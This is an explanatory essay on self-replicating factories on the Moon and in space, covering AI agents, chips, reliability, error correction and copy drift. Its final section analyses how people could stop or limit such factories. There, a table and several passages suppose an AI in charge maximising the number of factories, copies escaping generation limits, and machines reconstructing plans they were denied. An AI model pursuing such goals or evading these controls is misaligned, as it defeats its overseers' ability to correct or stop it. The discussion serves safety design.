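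Humanoid robots have started doing factory work too. In November 2025, Figure, an American robot maker, reported on a trial of about 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Its robots spent 1,250 hours loading more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into welding fixtures, for some 30,000 cars. These are the company's own figures, and they cover a single repetitive job. The hours average under four a day, while Shubov's production rates assume machines that work 20 hours a day. Figure also found that the robots' forearms failed more often than any other part, and people were there to fix them.

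Tests by the American company Physical Intelligence offer better evidence of how robots handle unfamiliar surroundings. In 2025 the company tested a robot model called π0.5 in homes that were not in the model's training data. Given a general instruction to clean a kitchen or bedroom, the robots worked through jobs lasting 10 to 15 minutes, though they made mistakes. Later that year the company trained a successor on the robots' own attempts and on corrections from human operators. This training more than doubled the robots' hourly output and roughly halved their failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and others assembled cardboard boxes for a factory.

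Metzger and colleagues define a mouse-like robot as one that improves through feedback, and they expected such robots by 2030. The successor model arguably meets the definition for a few tasks, although much of its learning took place in large computers between the trials, with people helping. Cardboard boxes also require less precision than machinery. A box with a flap two millimetres out of place still holds its contents, but a bearing that far out of line will wreck a shaft.

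AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps on their own, have advanced furthest in software. In 2024 a reader of *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* objected that language models were poor at breaking a job into smaller tasks and at detecting when a task was finished, and doubted that they would improve without a new kind of training. Training did change, and the agents improved a great deal. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that 16 copies of Claude, working in parallel for two weeks at a cost of about $20,000, had written a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long and could build the core of the Linux operating system.

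Writing compilers suits AI agents unusually well. Automatic tests can show within seconds whether a change worked, an established compiler can supply correct answers for comparison, and the agent can undo a bad change by restoring the previous version. A foundry has none of these advantages. At ten seconds per test, an agent can test 1,000 software changes in under three hours. Making 1,000 trial castings, at six hours and 20 kilograms of iron each, would take 250 days and 20 tons of iron, and the furnace would wear out along the way.

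The compiler is fairly direct evidence about the factory's desk work, such as writing control programs, revising drawings or searching records for the cause of a fault. It doesn't show whether such agents would follow their instructions, or whether a robot could pull a seized bearing off its shaft. The trials by Figure and Physical Intelligence are more relevant to physical work, but they cover only minutes or hours of narrow tasks, with people nearby. On this evidence, a lunar factory in which AI plans the work and robots do the routine parts looks plausible, but no one has demonstrated anything close to a factory that repairs itself for years without help.

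### Better AI needs parts the factory can't make

Replacing human operators with on-site AI makes the factory more dependent on advanced chips, which are among the hardest parts to make. It can therefore reduce the factory's closure, the share of its own parts that it can produce.

In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein wanted a probe that weighed under 100 kilograms, but the machines available for 3D printing electronics each weighed more than that. Their design therefore has the probe carry its electronics and solar cells from Earth instead of building them.

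Making the chips on site may not reduce the number of imported parts. In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, Szabo warns that if a factory tried to make the last one percent of what it needs, it could end up needing more imports, because each new machine requires parts and materials of its own. He adds that no good theory gives the minimum complexity at which a factory could make everything it needs, so nobody can say whether a given design could be made to do so.

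Metzger and colleagues think the factory can eventually make all its own electronics. They aim to make 90 percent of them on the Moon in the third generation, 95 percent in the fourth, 99 percent in the fifth and all of them in the sixth. The fourth generation uses chips from Earth to build lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. These machines need dust-free laboratories, and the model includes 80 tons of construction equipment for building the laboratories, about ten times the mass of the original seed.

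The first chips made on the Moon would have fewer transistors in the same space than chips from Earth. Metzger and colleagues consider them adequate for simple machines, but in their plan the robots have to become monkey-like just as they switch to these poorer chips. The forecast of cheap processors fast enough for human-like robots applied to processors from Earth. Larger or more numerous chips could make up the difference, but each robot would use more power and take longer to build.

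Ellery's vacuum-tube networks could support much less machine intelligence. *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022) proposes using a 3D printer to print the networks from instructions stored in magnetic memory. But *To evolve or not to evolve* lists printing a tube as still to be done, and *Self-replicating probes are imminent* claims only to have identified a way to print the circuits.

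Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors. If the tubes worked and weighed 10 grams each, that many would weigh 800,000 tons. Ellery's network would need far fewer parts than a general-purpose chip because it is wired for one task. But even a thousandth as many tubes would weigh 800 tons, eight times the mass of NASA's seed factory.

The most practical compromise is probably to concentrate the intelligence in a few places. Hein and Baxter consider a main probe that does the demanding computation for simpler ones. This avoids copying advanced computers on site, but a failure of the main probe impairs the whole group. Jensen's asteroid robots are a middle course, with a few capable spiders and many simple helpers. Metzger and colleagues would have one lunar laboratory make chips for every other site, so the network achieves closure even though no single factory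 does.

For a factory on the Moon, the most capable AI can stay on Earth, as the shed's AI stays in its data centre. The shed still needs some electronics of its own. They come in a one-kilogram "starter pack" with all its other non-steel parts, apparently including lubricant, which *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* wants to make as cheap as possible. A billion sheds would need a million tons of these packs. On Baffin Island that means a lot of shipping, but in space it would defeat much of the purpose of replication. (Imported chips would also give people on Earth some control over the factory.)

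### Power, heat and radiation

Hein and Baxter estimate that an AI with the computing power of a human brain would weigh 260 tons in the 2050s: 40 for the computers, 100 for solar cells, 100 for radiators and 20 for everything else. It would use about 100 megawatts. NASA's seed factory weighs 100 tons and has a nominal supply of 1.7 megawatts, so the AI would be 2.6 times as heavy as the factory and use nearly 60 times as much power.

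The estimate depends almost entirely on how many calculations per second it takes to match a brain, which is uncertain. Hein and Baxter assume 10²⁰. Moravec's figure was about 10¹⁴, a million times lower, which would reduce the weight of the computers from 40 tons to 40 grams. Today's AI doesn't simulate a brain, so the requirements of existing computers are a better guide.

A server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. Ten of these servers would add 1.3 tons to the seed and use 6 percent of its power, which seems manageable. But if the number of factories doubles every year, 512 are added in the tenth year, and equipping each with ten servers would take 666 tons of servers. Sharing servers between factories or using better chips would reduce this mass.

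Lunar nights are a bigger obstacle than the servers' mass. A night lasts about two weeks, and running one server through it would take about 3,600 kilowatt-hours, or 18 tons of batteries at 200 watt-hours per kilogram. A solar-powered factory stands idle at night anyway, so most factories would do better to switch the servers off and leave a small computer to monitor the equipment. Metzger and colleagues expect some sites near the poles to have enough sunlight to run 70 percent of the time. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes using nuclear reactors, built from lunar resources, that can run day and night.

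Computers are also harder to cool in a vacuum, where there is no air to carry heat away and radiators have to do it. Hein and Baxter expect future radiators to shed about a kilowatt per kilogram, so ten servers would need only about 100 kilograms of radiators.

Radiation may be harder to deal with. Cosmic rays can corrupt data or destroy a circuit, and the Moon has neither a thick atmosphere nor a global magnetic field to stop them. Engineers have traditionally used radiation-hardened processors, which are much slower. Hein and Baxter say that spacecraft processors lag those on Earth by a factor of about a hundred. Ordinary chips can survive for a while, though. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter flew on Mars for nearly three years with a smartphone processor, though Mars's thin atmosphere blocks some of the radiation.

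Unlike a spacecraft, a factory can shield its main computers by burying them under a few metres of soil. Robots working outside won't have that protection, which is another reason to give them simple, robust chips and keep the demanding software underground. Even buried computers will fail eventually. Hein and Baxter suggest building them from modules that robots can replace with stored spares, which for a long time would have to come from Earth.

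## How reliable must the factory and its copies be?

A family of self-replicating factories grows only if each factory produces more than one working copy before it wears out. If *q* is the share of copies that work, *L* is a factory's lifetime and *T* is the time it takes to build a copy, the condition for growth is

qL / T > 1

L/T is the number of copies a factory has time to attempt. A factory that lasts ten years and takes a year per copy gets ten attempts, so more than one in ten has to succeed. Living things can manage with far lower success rates because they make many more attempts. A dandelion that produces 2,000 seeds needs only one of them to grow up and do the same. Marinko (2026) describes much the same condition in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, writing that replication must outrun degradation.

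Bad copies can slow growth considerably without stopping it. If no factory wears out and each attempts one copy a year, a single factory grows to 1,024 in ten years when every copy works, but to only about 23 when 37 percent of them work.

### Ten thousand parts

Suppose a copy has 10,000 parts that must all be good for it to work, and nobody can repair it. If each part is good with probability *p*, independently of the others, the copy works with probability q = p^10,000.

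| Good parts | Average number of bad parts per copy | Share of copies that work (*q*) | Attempts per working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.999% | 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.00005 | 22,000 |

If each part were 99.9 percent reliable, a factory that builds one copy a year would have to run for about 22,000 years to produce one that works. A car has around 30,000 parts, counting every screw, so even if each part were 99.99 percent reliable, only one car in twenty would work. Car makers do far better than this because they inspect parts and fix faulty cars.

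Inspecting parts before assembly is very effective. If inspection catches 99 percent of the bad parts, the share of good parts rises from 99.9 percent to 99.999 percent, and *q* rises from 0.00005 to 0.90. The factory has to remake only about ten parts in every 10,000, but it needs time to measure every part, and it has to build or import the measuring instruments.

Spares help too. If every part has a duplicate that can take over from it, the copy fails only if both parts in a pair are bad. When 99.9 percent of parts are good, that happens to one pair in a million, and *q* is 0.99. But the copy now has twice as many parts, which could double its build time, and some parts, such as the wall of a furnace, are hard to duplicate.

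Repair achieves much of this with less material. A copy with ten bad parts doesn't have to be scrapped if someone can find and replace them. The NASA team's "fertility test", which makes the copy build another copy, would reveal faults that part-by-part inspection misses. But the test takes as long as building another factory, so it makes more sense for the first few copies than for all of them.

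Repair also lengthens a factory's life. Suppose a furnace breaks down once a year and takes a week to repair. A factory with one furnace stops casting for a week each year. A factory with two furnaces, either of which can do the work, stops for only about three hours a year if the breakdowns are independent. *physics question*, a mailing-list post about data storage, points out that the reliability of such systems depends on the ratio of repair time to time between failures, so halving the repair time helps as much as doubling the time between failures. Quick repairs can therefore partly compensate for parts that don't last, which helps a factory that has to make its machines from crude materials.

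### Errors in the plans

A copy can inherit errors in its plans or in its tools. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) notes that coding and digital redundancy can deal with errors in information, while physical errors require measurement, feedback and testing.

Engineers can make errors in the plans extremely rare by using error-correcting codes, which store extra bits that let a computer work out which bits have changed. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Ellery suggests several such codes for self-replicating machines. One of them, the Golay code, turns every 12 bits into a block of 23 and can correct up to three errors in the block.

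Suppose one bit in a million flips between checks. Without an error-correcting code, the trillion bits that the NASA team allowed for its factory's instructions would pick up about a million errors. The Golay code can correct a 23-bit block unless four or more of its bits flip, and the chance of that happening anywhere in the instructions is less than one in a billion. The code nearly doubles the memory needed.

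The computer has to keep checking because stored information decays unless something actively maintains it (Gács, 1986). If the factory missed a thousand checks in a row, about 700 blocks would be impossible to correct.

*Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) describes a set of simple machines that build copies from coded instructions. According to the paper, a single flipped bit should have little effect, but a missing or extra bit should have a profound one, presumably because it shifts every instruction that follows. The Golay code can't correct such a shift. Storing the plans in numbered blocks would limit the damage to one block.

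A new factory in the solar system can also check its plans against a master copy on Earth. The factory calculates a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit of its instructions, and engineers on Earth compare it with the master copy's checksum. Transmitting a trillion bits from Mars would take nearly six days by relay satellite, but a 256-bit checksum takes a fraction of a second to transmit, even over the slow direct link.

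The computers that run these checks can also make mistakes. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, considered how a machine can give reliable results when every component sometimes fails. His basic method was a majority vote, in which three circuits do the same calculation and another component passes on the answer that at least two give. If each circuit is wrong 1 percent of the time, at least two are wrong at once only about 0.03 percent of the time. But if the voting component also fails 1 percent of the time, the result is still wrong about 1.03 percent of the time.

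The vote therefore can't make the result more reliable than the voter, but it stops errors from building up. A calculation with 100 steps and no votes would have a 63 percent chance of at least one error. To do better than a single voter, von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of wires and took the signal that most of them carried. A few wires in the bundle usually carry the wrong signal, but repeated voting among them keeps the majority correct almost always. Leverentz and Thomas (2018), in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, report that designers can drive the probability of error to zero with enough redundancy.

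Voting can't control errors if a three-way voter fails more than one time in six, and practical circuits need much better components than that. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalls in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because they required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

A factory can use voting among redundant computers and thermometers to tolerate faults in some of them, but voting can't fix a mechanical failure such as a seized bearing. The factory has to inspect and repair its machinery, and both tasks require accurate tools.

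### Drift in the tools

Readers of Centauri Dreams' *Robotic Networks Among the Stars* (2012) disagreed about whether copies inherit physical errors. One argued that a replicator would make mistakes when duplicating chips, circuits and mechanisms, so mutations would be inevitable. Another replied that variation in manufacturing doesn't matter, because it won't pass to the next generation.

A factory can pass some of its defects on to its copy, but not all of them. If a factory has a bent bracket, its copy won't inherit the bend, because the factory makes the new bracket from the plans. But a worn lathe that cuts the parts for the next lathe can pass on its inaccuracy, even if the plans are perfect.

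Errors in measuring standards are especially hard to notice. Suppose each factory makes its copy's master gauge 0.01 percent too short. Everything the copy makes with that gauge is slightly too small, but the parts fit one another and pass inspection. After ten generations the error has grown to 0.1 percent, and a 50-millimetre shaft is 0.05 millimetres too thin. This may go unnoticed until the shaft has to fit an imported bearing, which typically allows an error of around 0.02 millimetres.

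The simplest solution is to send every new factory a set of gauges from Earth instead of copying the standard, since gauges weigh little. A factory could also check its gauges using laser light of a known wavelength as a standard of length and the melting point of pure aluminium as a standard of temperature, but it would still need a good laser and some very pure aluminium.

Some methods even produce results more accurate than the tools used. In the 19th century, toolmakers learned to make flat plates without a flat plate to copy, by scraping three plates until each matched the other two. Two plates can match if one bulges and the other is hollow, but three can all match only if they are all flat. Copying therefore doesn't have to lose accuracy, but a person or machine has to compare the parts.

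### Error catastrophe

Biologists use the term "error catastrophe" for two different ways in which a self-copying system can collapse.

One affects the plans. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that a self-copying molecule keeps its information only if its correct copies outbreed the faulty ones. Suppose that it has *n* letters, that each has a probability *u* of changing when the molecule is copied, and that the correct version reproduces *s* times as fast as the faulty ones. The correct version survives if

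s × (1 − u)^n > 1

This has the same form as the growth condition for factories, with letters in place of parts. If *s* is 2.7, a molecule with 10,000 letters survives only if fewer than about one letter in 10,000 changes. *How Much Information Can Natural Selection Maintain?* (Altenberg, 2019) quotes Eigen and Schuster as saying that beyond the threshold the information "will disintegrate irreversibly". A factory with error-correcting codes can stay very far from this threshold.

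The other collapse affects the machinery. The ribosomes that make a cell's proteins contain proteins themselves, so inaccurate ribosomes build worse ribosomes. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, explains that this collapse also has a threshold. If ribosomes are accurate enough, as they normally are in living cells, their error rate settles at a steady level. Otherwise, each generation is worse than the last until the cell can't make proteins at all.

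Kowald suggests that something similar could explain why nobody has found an alien self-replicating probe in the solar system. In his model, each copy works 5 percent less well than its parent, so after *n* generations its quality is

S = 0.95^n

and the time it needs to build the next copy is proportional to

1 / (S − 0.1)

Replication stops when quality falls to 10 percent, which happens after 45 generations. By then it is already very slow. The first copy takes 500 years to replicate, the tenth generation 1.7 times as long, and the fortieth about 30 times as long. If stars are 5 light years apart, the probes never get further than 225 light years from home.

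The 5 percent is an assumption, so the model shows what drift would do but not how fast real machines would drift. Kowald also concedes that more precise production could prevent the collapse, but argues that designers wouldn't choose it. Precision takes time, and he thinks nobody with a limited lifespan would accept the delay to get copies that work thousands of years later. Designers would instead make the copies accurate enough to last for as many generations as they need.

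This reasoning suits a lunar factory well, since its owners may not need many generations. If every factory copies itself once a year, one seed becomes a family of 1,024 after ten years. Only one of those factories is ten generations from the seed, and the average is five. If each copy lost 5 percent of its parent's quality, the family's average quality would still be 78 percent of the seed's. The family would grow more slowly than planned, but it would not be close to collapse.

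In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Ellery replies to Kowald that designers can make replication as faithful as they like with error-correcting codes. But those codes protect the plans, and Kowald says his kind of drift happens "without a single bit being changed" in the computers. Comparing the plans with a master copy has the same limitation.

Ellery makes two better points. One is that a machine able to make all its own parts can also replace them, although a replacement made with a worn tool may have the same fault. The other is that replication produces huge numbers in few generations. He calculates that 24 generations would yield more probes than there are stars in the Galaxy. On Kowald's assumptions, quality would then be 29 percent, still above the level at which replication stops. (For the Galaxy this doesn't quite work. Ellery assumes that a probe flies about 10 light years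 to the next star, so 24 generations would take the probes only 240 light years. A factory on the Moon has no such problem.)

Project Dyson's *Self-Replication* (2026), an unreviewed simulation by a volunteer group, roughly compares the effects of drift in copy quality and the need for imports. Each run starts with one factory and has a target of 10,000. When copies are as good as their parents, every run reaches the target, whether the factories make 85 or 99 percent of their own mass. When quality falls by 5 percent per generation, 31 percent of runs never reach it. These figures deserve little weight, partly because the group gives two different times, 15 and 27 years, for apparently the same error-free case.

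The group's remedies are sensible, though. Each new factory would have to pass a test before it could replicate, and one that failed would make only goods. The owners would also periodically start new lines from better seeds. On the Moon, that could mean sending a new set of machine tools from Earth every few generations.

### A metallurgist's doubts

Marinko, who spent his career in metallurgy and industrial process engineering, doubts that a self-replicating machine would get far enough for drift to matter. He complains that most discussions devote a single sentence to the hardest step, mining local material and building a copy from it.

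Industry on Earth concentrates ore using gravity, water and air, and an asteroid offers almost none of these. Magnetic and electrostatic sorting might work instead, but nobody has demonstrated either on an industrial scale in microgravity, and both work poorly on fine, clingy, electrically charged dust. Furnaces need heat-resistant linings, and making those linings requires a furnace. Wire insulation is also a problem, because on Earth it is nearly always plastic.

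Readers answered some of these objections within days. In a follow-up, *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026), Marinko conceded that carbon for plastics is common in space, though he still thinks it would be hard to concentrate. He also accepted that an electric coil can melt metal and suspend it magnetically, so the furnace needs no lining. But the suspended metal loses heat quickly without a lining around it, and extracting metal from oxide still requires a hot, lined container. Abelard Lindsey, a reader with industry experience, estimated that suitable linings would take a decade or two to develop, which Marinko called fair.

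Low gravity can also make the steel worse. On Earth, gravity helps separate molten steel from the lighter oxides, but in very weak gravity the two may freeze together. Marinko explains that an oxide speck a thousandth of a millimetre across can start a crack in a bearing under load. If dirty steel cuts a bearing's life from ten years to two, the factory has to make five times as many replacements, which leaves less capacity for making copies. Readers suggested spinning the furnace, which could help on an asteroid. The Moon has a sixth of Earth's gravity, so separation should work there, though more slowly.

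Another reader, Randy Chung, proposed starting with crude tools and using them to build better ones, as people did on Earth. Marinko replied that people had a whole planet's concentrated ores, water and air, and that nobody has calculated what each step would cost in space. Readers also pointed out that living things replicate well. Marinko answered that a machine, unlike life, has to work to precise tolerances and on schedule.

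Marinko writes about interstellar probes, so some of his objections don't apply to factories near Earth. He worries that machines would have to survive a journey of tens of thousands of years, when the best evidence, from the Voyager spacecraft, covers about 50, but a seed reaches the Moon in days. He also objects that a factory which can't make the last 1 percent of itself stops when its stock of imported parts runs out. A stock of 100 tons, at 4 tons per copy, would last for 25 copies, but a factory on the Moon can get more parts by rocket.

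His doubts about materials are harder to dismiss. He has asked for a complete process, with every input listed, for turning asteroid material into finished machine parts. He is now trying to design a self-replicating probe on paper and plans to publish a list of everything the probe can't make.

Morris Jones, an Australian space analyst, similarly said in a 2017 conference talk that self-replicating starships are probably impossible or impractical (Mansfield, 2017, *Are Self-Replicating Starships Practical*). Besides copying itself, such a starship needs propulsion and may have to work for centuries. Jones added that there are easier ways to explore the Galaxy and that badly designed replicators might get out of control.

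The equivalent question for the Moon is whether it would be easier just to ship the machinery. Ellery answers in terms of cost, assuming a price of $2 million per kilogram delivered to the Moon. At that price, delivering a one-ton seed costs $2 billion. If the seed grows into 1,000 factories, the delivery cost falls to $2,000 per kilogram of factory. If only 37 percent of them worked, it would still be about $5,400. Failed copies therefore harm the schedule more than the economic case, as long as the growth condition holds. However, the calculation omits the cost of developing the processes that Marinko doubts, and cheaper rockets would weaken the economic case.

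### Who recovers better from faults, people or machines?

People recover from faults slowly, but they can work out how to handle a fault that nobody expected. Centauri Dreams gives several examples from spaceflight. Engineers retrieved data about Jupiter's moon Europa from the Galileo probe after its main antenna failed, and they found a way to steady the Kepler space telescope so it could keep observing. In November 2023 Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data. Engineers traced the problem to one memory chip and moved the affected code elsewhere, but getting readable data again took five months, partly because each exchange with the spacecraft took about 45 hours.

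People also cause faults. In 1982 a mistaken command from Earth overwrote the software that pointed the Viking 1 lander's antenna, and NASA never heard from it again. In 2023 another wrong command turned Voyager 2's antenna away from Earth. Engineers restored contact two weeks later by transmitting a very strong signal. If that hadn't worked, the spacecraft was programmed to realign its antenna in October.

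Software responds much faster than people and doesn't get tired, but it may do nothing useful about a fault it doesn't recognise. The harm depends on how many such faults there are. The factory in the earlier example has 100 stoppages a day, 10 of which have rare causes. Suppose it has 1,000 machines, the software clears every common fault but none of the rare ones, and each uncleared fault permanently disables a machine. The factory then loses ten machines a day. If it needs a year to copy itself, it makes fewer than three machines a day, so it would soon shut down. If people solve 99 percent of the rare faults, it loses only one machine every ten days, which it can easily replace.

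A factory whose software handles 90 percent of stoppages might still be unable to survive on its own. People or better software could handle the rest, but nobody has compared the two on the faults of a lunar factory, because no lunar factory has been built.

The spaceflight examples are also easier in that engineers solved all of those problems by sending commands. A factory will have seized shafts and cracked furnaces that need physical repair. One reader of Marinko's first article wondered how to fix such problems from far away without sending people and keeping them alive. He suggested keeping a physical twin of the factory near the Moon. NASA already does something similar with a full-size copy of its Perseverance rover at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A twin lets engineers test a repair before a robot attempts it, though it won't have the original's wear and dust.

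### When all the copies fail together

A large family of factories should be very safe if its members fail independently, because a working factory can replace a broken one. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) shows that, under this assumption, something can have a chance of surviving forever even if the number of its copies grows only logarithmically with time, far slower than exponentially. But factories that share a design and software may not fail independently.

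Suppose a factory has three controllers, any one of which can run it, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a million. If 5 percent of the failures come from a shared cause that disables all three, such as a software bug, the chance rises to about one in 2,000, and adding more identical controllers hardly lowers it.

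The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, had a main and a backup navigation computer running the same software. Both shut down within a tenth of a second of each other because the software could not handle an unexpectedly large number. The rocket veered off course and blew up less than a minute after launch.

Shared failures also undermine inspection. If a factory and its copy use the same AI model to find bad parts, neither will notice a defect that the model can't recognise. A human inspector would probably miss different defects, as would a model trained separately on other data. But human operators with the same training and displays can also misread a fault in the same way.

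In *The Stability of Biological Systems*, McCulloch recalls that von Neumann used to ask how he could still think and walk after three glasses of whiskey, which must affect all his neurons at once. Majority voting can't explain this, because all the neurons shift together. Engineers can protect against some shared disturbances by using components that respond to them differently. For example, if one type of sensor reads too high in the cold and another reads too low, a sudden disagreement between their readings reveals the problem.

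Factories with different designs need more kinds of spare parts, however, and a solution found at one may not work at another. Owners could avoid these problems by keeping the factories alike but not changing them all at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, many of which had to be fixed by hand. If the owners of 1,024 factories install an update at one of them and wait a month before updating the rest, a bad update will probably stop only that factory. But when the update fixes a serious fault, the other 1,023 have to run with that fault for another month.

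## How could a growing factory be stopped or kept within limits?

People could stop a growing factory by sending it a command, withholding parts it can't make, or building a limit into its machines before launch. Each method works against only some dangers, and a few make a different danger worse.

In a 1972 lecture that Freitas and Merkle quote, the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined a single "egg machine" that grows into an industry of any size. He warned that unwise use would be "a rapid road to ecological disaster". He assumed that people would always control the programs, but that control could fail in several ways.

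| Danger | Example | Effect of more autonomy | Effect of more human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted growth | Factories keep copying after there are enough of them | Worse | Better |
| Inherited change | Copies drift away from the design people approved | Worse | Better |
| Wrong goal | The AI in charge maximises the number of factories instead of useful goods | Worse | Better |
| Operator error | Someone sends a bad command to every factory at once | Better | Worse |
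| Seizure by an outsider | A hacker steals the command codes | Depends on the radio links | Worse |
| Seizure by one group | Some of the owners use the factories against the rest | Worse | Better, if many people share control |

Running a factory from Earth gives outsiders more ways to seize it, because every operator's password and every command link is a possible way in. But a large staff also makes it harder for the factory's own leaders to misuse it. A group that wants to misuse a factory with 10,000 operators needs many of them to cooperate, whereas misusing an autonomous factory may require only the codes that control it.

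### How fast would a runaway be?

The best-known warning about runaway replication concerns microscopic machines. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler described artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere within days, a scenario later called "grey goo". Freitas and Merkle cite a reply that grey goo would have to combine five capabilities, including mobility, in one small machine.

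A space factory would be much slower and much easier to see. NASA's lunar design covers a disk 120 metres across. If one such factory doubled every year and every copy found free ground, the factories would cover 370 square kilometres after 15 years, about a thousandth of one percent of the Moon. They would cover the whole Moon after about 32 years, though crowding would delay this.

People would therefore have years to respond, but each year of delay would double the number of factories they had to shut down. They could also count the factories without relying on the factories' own reports. According to *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has mapped the Moon at a resolution of half a metre, which is sharp enough to show a 120-metre disk.

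### A limit on generations

In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) borrows a limit on replication from living cells. The ends of a cell's chromosomes carry repeated stretches of DNA called telomeres, which lose 50 to 200 letters each time the cell divides. After about 50 divisions, the telomeres are too short for the cell to keep dividing.

Ellery's machine stores its plans in magnetic core memory, which records each bit as the direction of magnetisation of a small ring. The plans have a tail of blank memory cells attached. Before each round of copying, the machine physically removes one cell from its own tail. It then builds a blank memory for the new machine, with an equally short tail, and copies the plans into it. The copying ends when the tail is gone. Ellery prefers removing hardware to lowering a number in software because removing hardware is more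 robust.

Suppose that each factory builds two copies and then stops copying for good. After *G* generations, the total is

N = 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^G = 2^(G+1) − 1

Ten generations give 2,047 factories. If a factory builds one copy a year, the last of them is finished after 20 years.

The cap depends on what the counter counts. In Ellery's scheme, parents keep copying alongside their offspring until their tails run out. If each machine makes *r* copies per generation, the total after *i* generations is (1 + r)^i. Two copies per generation over ten generations would give 59,049 machines, compared with 2,047 if each machine stopped after making its first two copies. He proposes 13 generations for the Moon, which would give about 1.6 million machines. If the parent's tail didn't shorten at all, there would be no cap, because the original factory could keep producing new families forever.

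A machine that makes two copies per generation also needs a second counter to track when it has made both. Ellery warns that if this counter sticks, the machine could keep copying itself without shortening its tail any further. He compares this to cancer, in which cells keep dividing past their normal limit.

A machine that builds one copy per generation doesn't need the second counter. Ellery still prefers two copies, because reaching about 1.5 million machines then takes 13 generations instead of 20 or 21. But having fewer generations saves time only if a factory can build two copies as quickly as one. If each copy takes a year, 13 generations of two copies take 26 years, while 21 generations of one copy take 21 years. Building one copy per generation would then be faster, and the simpler counter would also make it safer.

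Even a simple counter can fail. A machine's own tail can only get shorter, but the machine has to build each offspring's tail from new parts and might make it too long. A family of 2,047 factories has 2,046 chances for this error. If one tail in 10,000 has a fault that removes the limit, the chance of at least one unlimited line is nearly one in five.

Three separate counters, any one of which could stop the copying, would reduce this chance to about two in a billion if they failed independently. They would also stop some healthy factories by mistake, which would reduce output but not safety.

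As a last defence, Ellery suggests storing a computer virus in each machine that would activate if the machine started a third copy in one generation. The virus would rewrite the machine's neural networks so that they could only output their own settings. He considered setting every connection to zero instead, but the tiny metal whiskers that sometimes grow in electronics might reconnect the circuits. However, a hacker who could trigger the virus could disable every factory.

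A counter that limits the number of copies does not limit how large a single factory can grow. NASA's expanding design never produces a separate copy, so its owners would have to limit its mass or power supply instead.

### Machines that hold no plans

Designers could leave the plans out of the machines instead of counting copies. In the "broadcast architecture" developed by Ralph Merkle, one central computer holds the plans and sends instructions to many simple constructors. Each constructor carries out the steps as they arrive and stores no description of what it is building, so replication stops if the broadcasts stop.

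Living cells have a similar arrangement. Freitas and Merkle point out that the nucleus sends out copies of genetic instructions, and up to ten million ribosomes build proteins from them. Blocking these copies stops production. In one experiment they cite, a blocking molecule cut production of one protein by 98 percent.

Merkle designed the architecture for molecular machines, whose parts are identical. Factories would be harder to control by sending instructions for each movement, because a movement that fits a bearing at one site may miss it at another. On Mars, the signal delay rules out sending these instructions from Earth. A workable version would let the machines keep general skills, such as fitting bearings, and send them the drawings for a new factory a little at a time.

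The radio link could carry the factory's instructions. NASA's upper estimate for their size was a trillion bits, and sending them over a year would take about 32,000 bits per second. A relay satellite at Mars can easily handle that rate, and one broadcast could serve every factory building the same design.

The safeguard works only if the machines can't save the drawings or work them out, which becomes less likely as the AI improves. Software that can redesign a broken furnace could probably measure a working one and draw up plans for another. Freitas and Merkle suggest that less abstract instructions are safer. A factory on Mars needs nearly the opposite of Merkle's safe constructor, because a supervisor on Earth has to give abstract instructions, such as "insert the bearing", to cope with the signal delay.

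*To evolve or not to evolve*, by Ellery and the computer scientist A. E. Eiben, proposes other limits on the machines' abilities. Their neural networks would have fixed settings, so the machines couldn't learn while working. Their radios could receive messages but not transmit to one another, so the machines couldn't pool their computing power. But Ellery and Eiben concede that printed circuits vary and may need adjustment after manufacture, which fixed settings could prevent. The factories also couldn't share solutions to faults directly, so every report would have to go through Earth or some other centre.

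Central control also gives an attacker more to gain, because whoever takes over the transmitter controls every constructor that receives its commands. An operator's mistake affects all of them too.

### Withholding parts

A factory that depends on imported parts stops multiplying when deliveries stop. Freitas and Merkle use the term "vitamin architecture" for designs that create this dependence on purpose. Such a design has a major advantage over a shutdown command because it works regardless of what the factory's software does.

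Ellery and Eiben propose two such switches for a lunar factory. One is salt, which supplies sodium and chlorine, both scarce on the Moon. Without salt from Earth, the factory can't make the reagents it needs for its strongest magnets, clear glass or silicone. The other is a group of metals (tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium) that would come from asteroid debris mined at a central site near the lunar south pole. The factory would need them to make tool steel and cathodes for vacuum tubes.

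Whether these switches work depends on where the factory is. Ellery and Eiben note that withholding salt would not work on Mars, and that a central supply site becomes a bottleneck as the factories multiply. A factory might also find a substitute, or another supplier might break the embargo. At most sites, chips are a better thing to withhold than salt because they are so hard to make from local materials, and they are also easy to count. If every robot needs a processor from Earth and the owners have delivered 1,000, there can't be more than 1,000 working robots, even if the robots take processors from one another.

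Withholding imported parts is a less effective way to limit growth if factories keep stocks of them. If factories that double yearly store six months' worth of imports, they can grow by another 41 percent after the last delivery. Smaller stocks would give tighter control, but a delayed rocket would then stop production. Withholding parts is also a slow way to close a factory, because the factory can keep running until its existing parts wear out. If the same parts serve as spares, the owners can't block new copies for long without also ruining the factories they want to keep.

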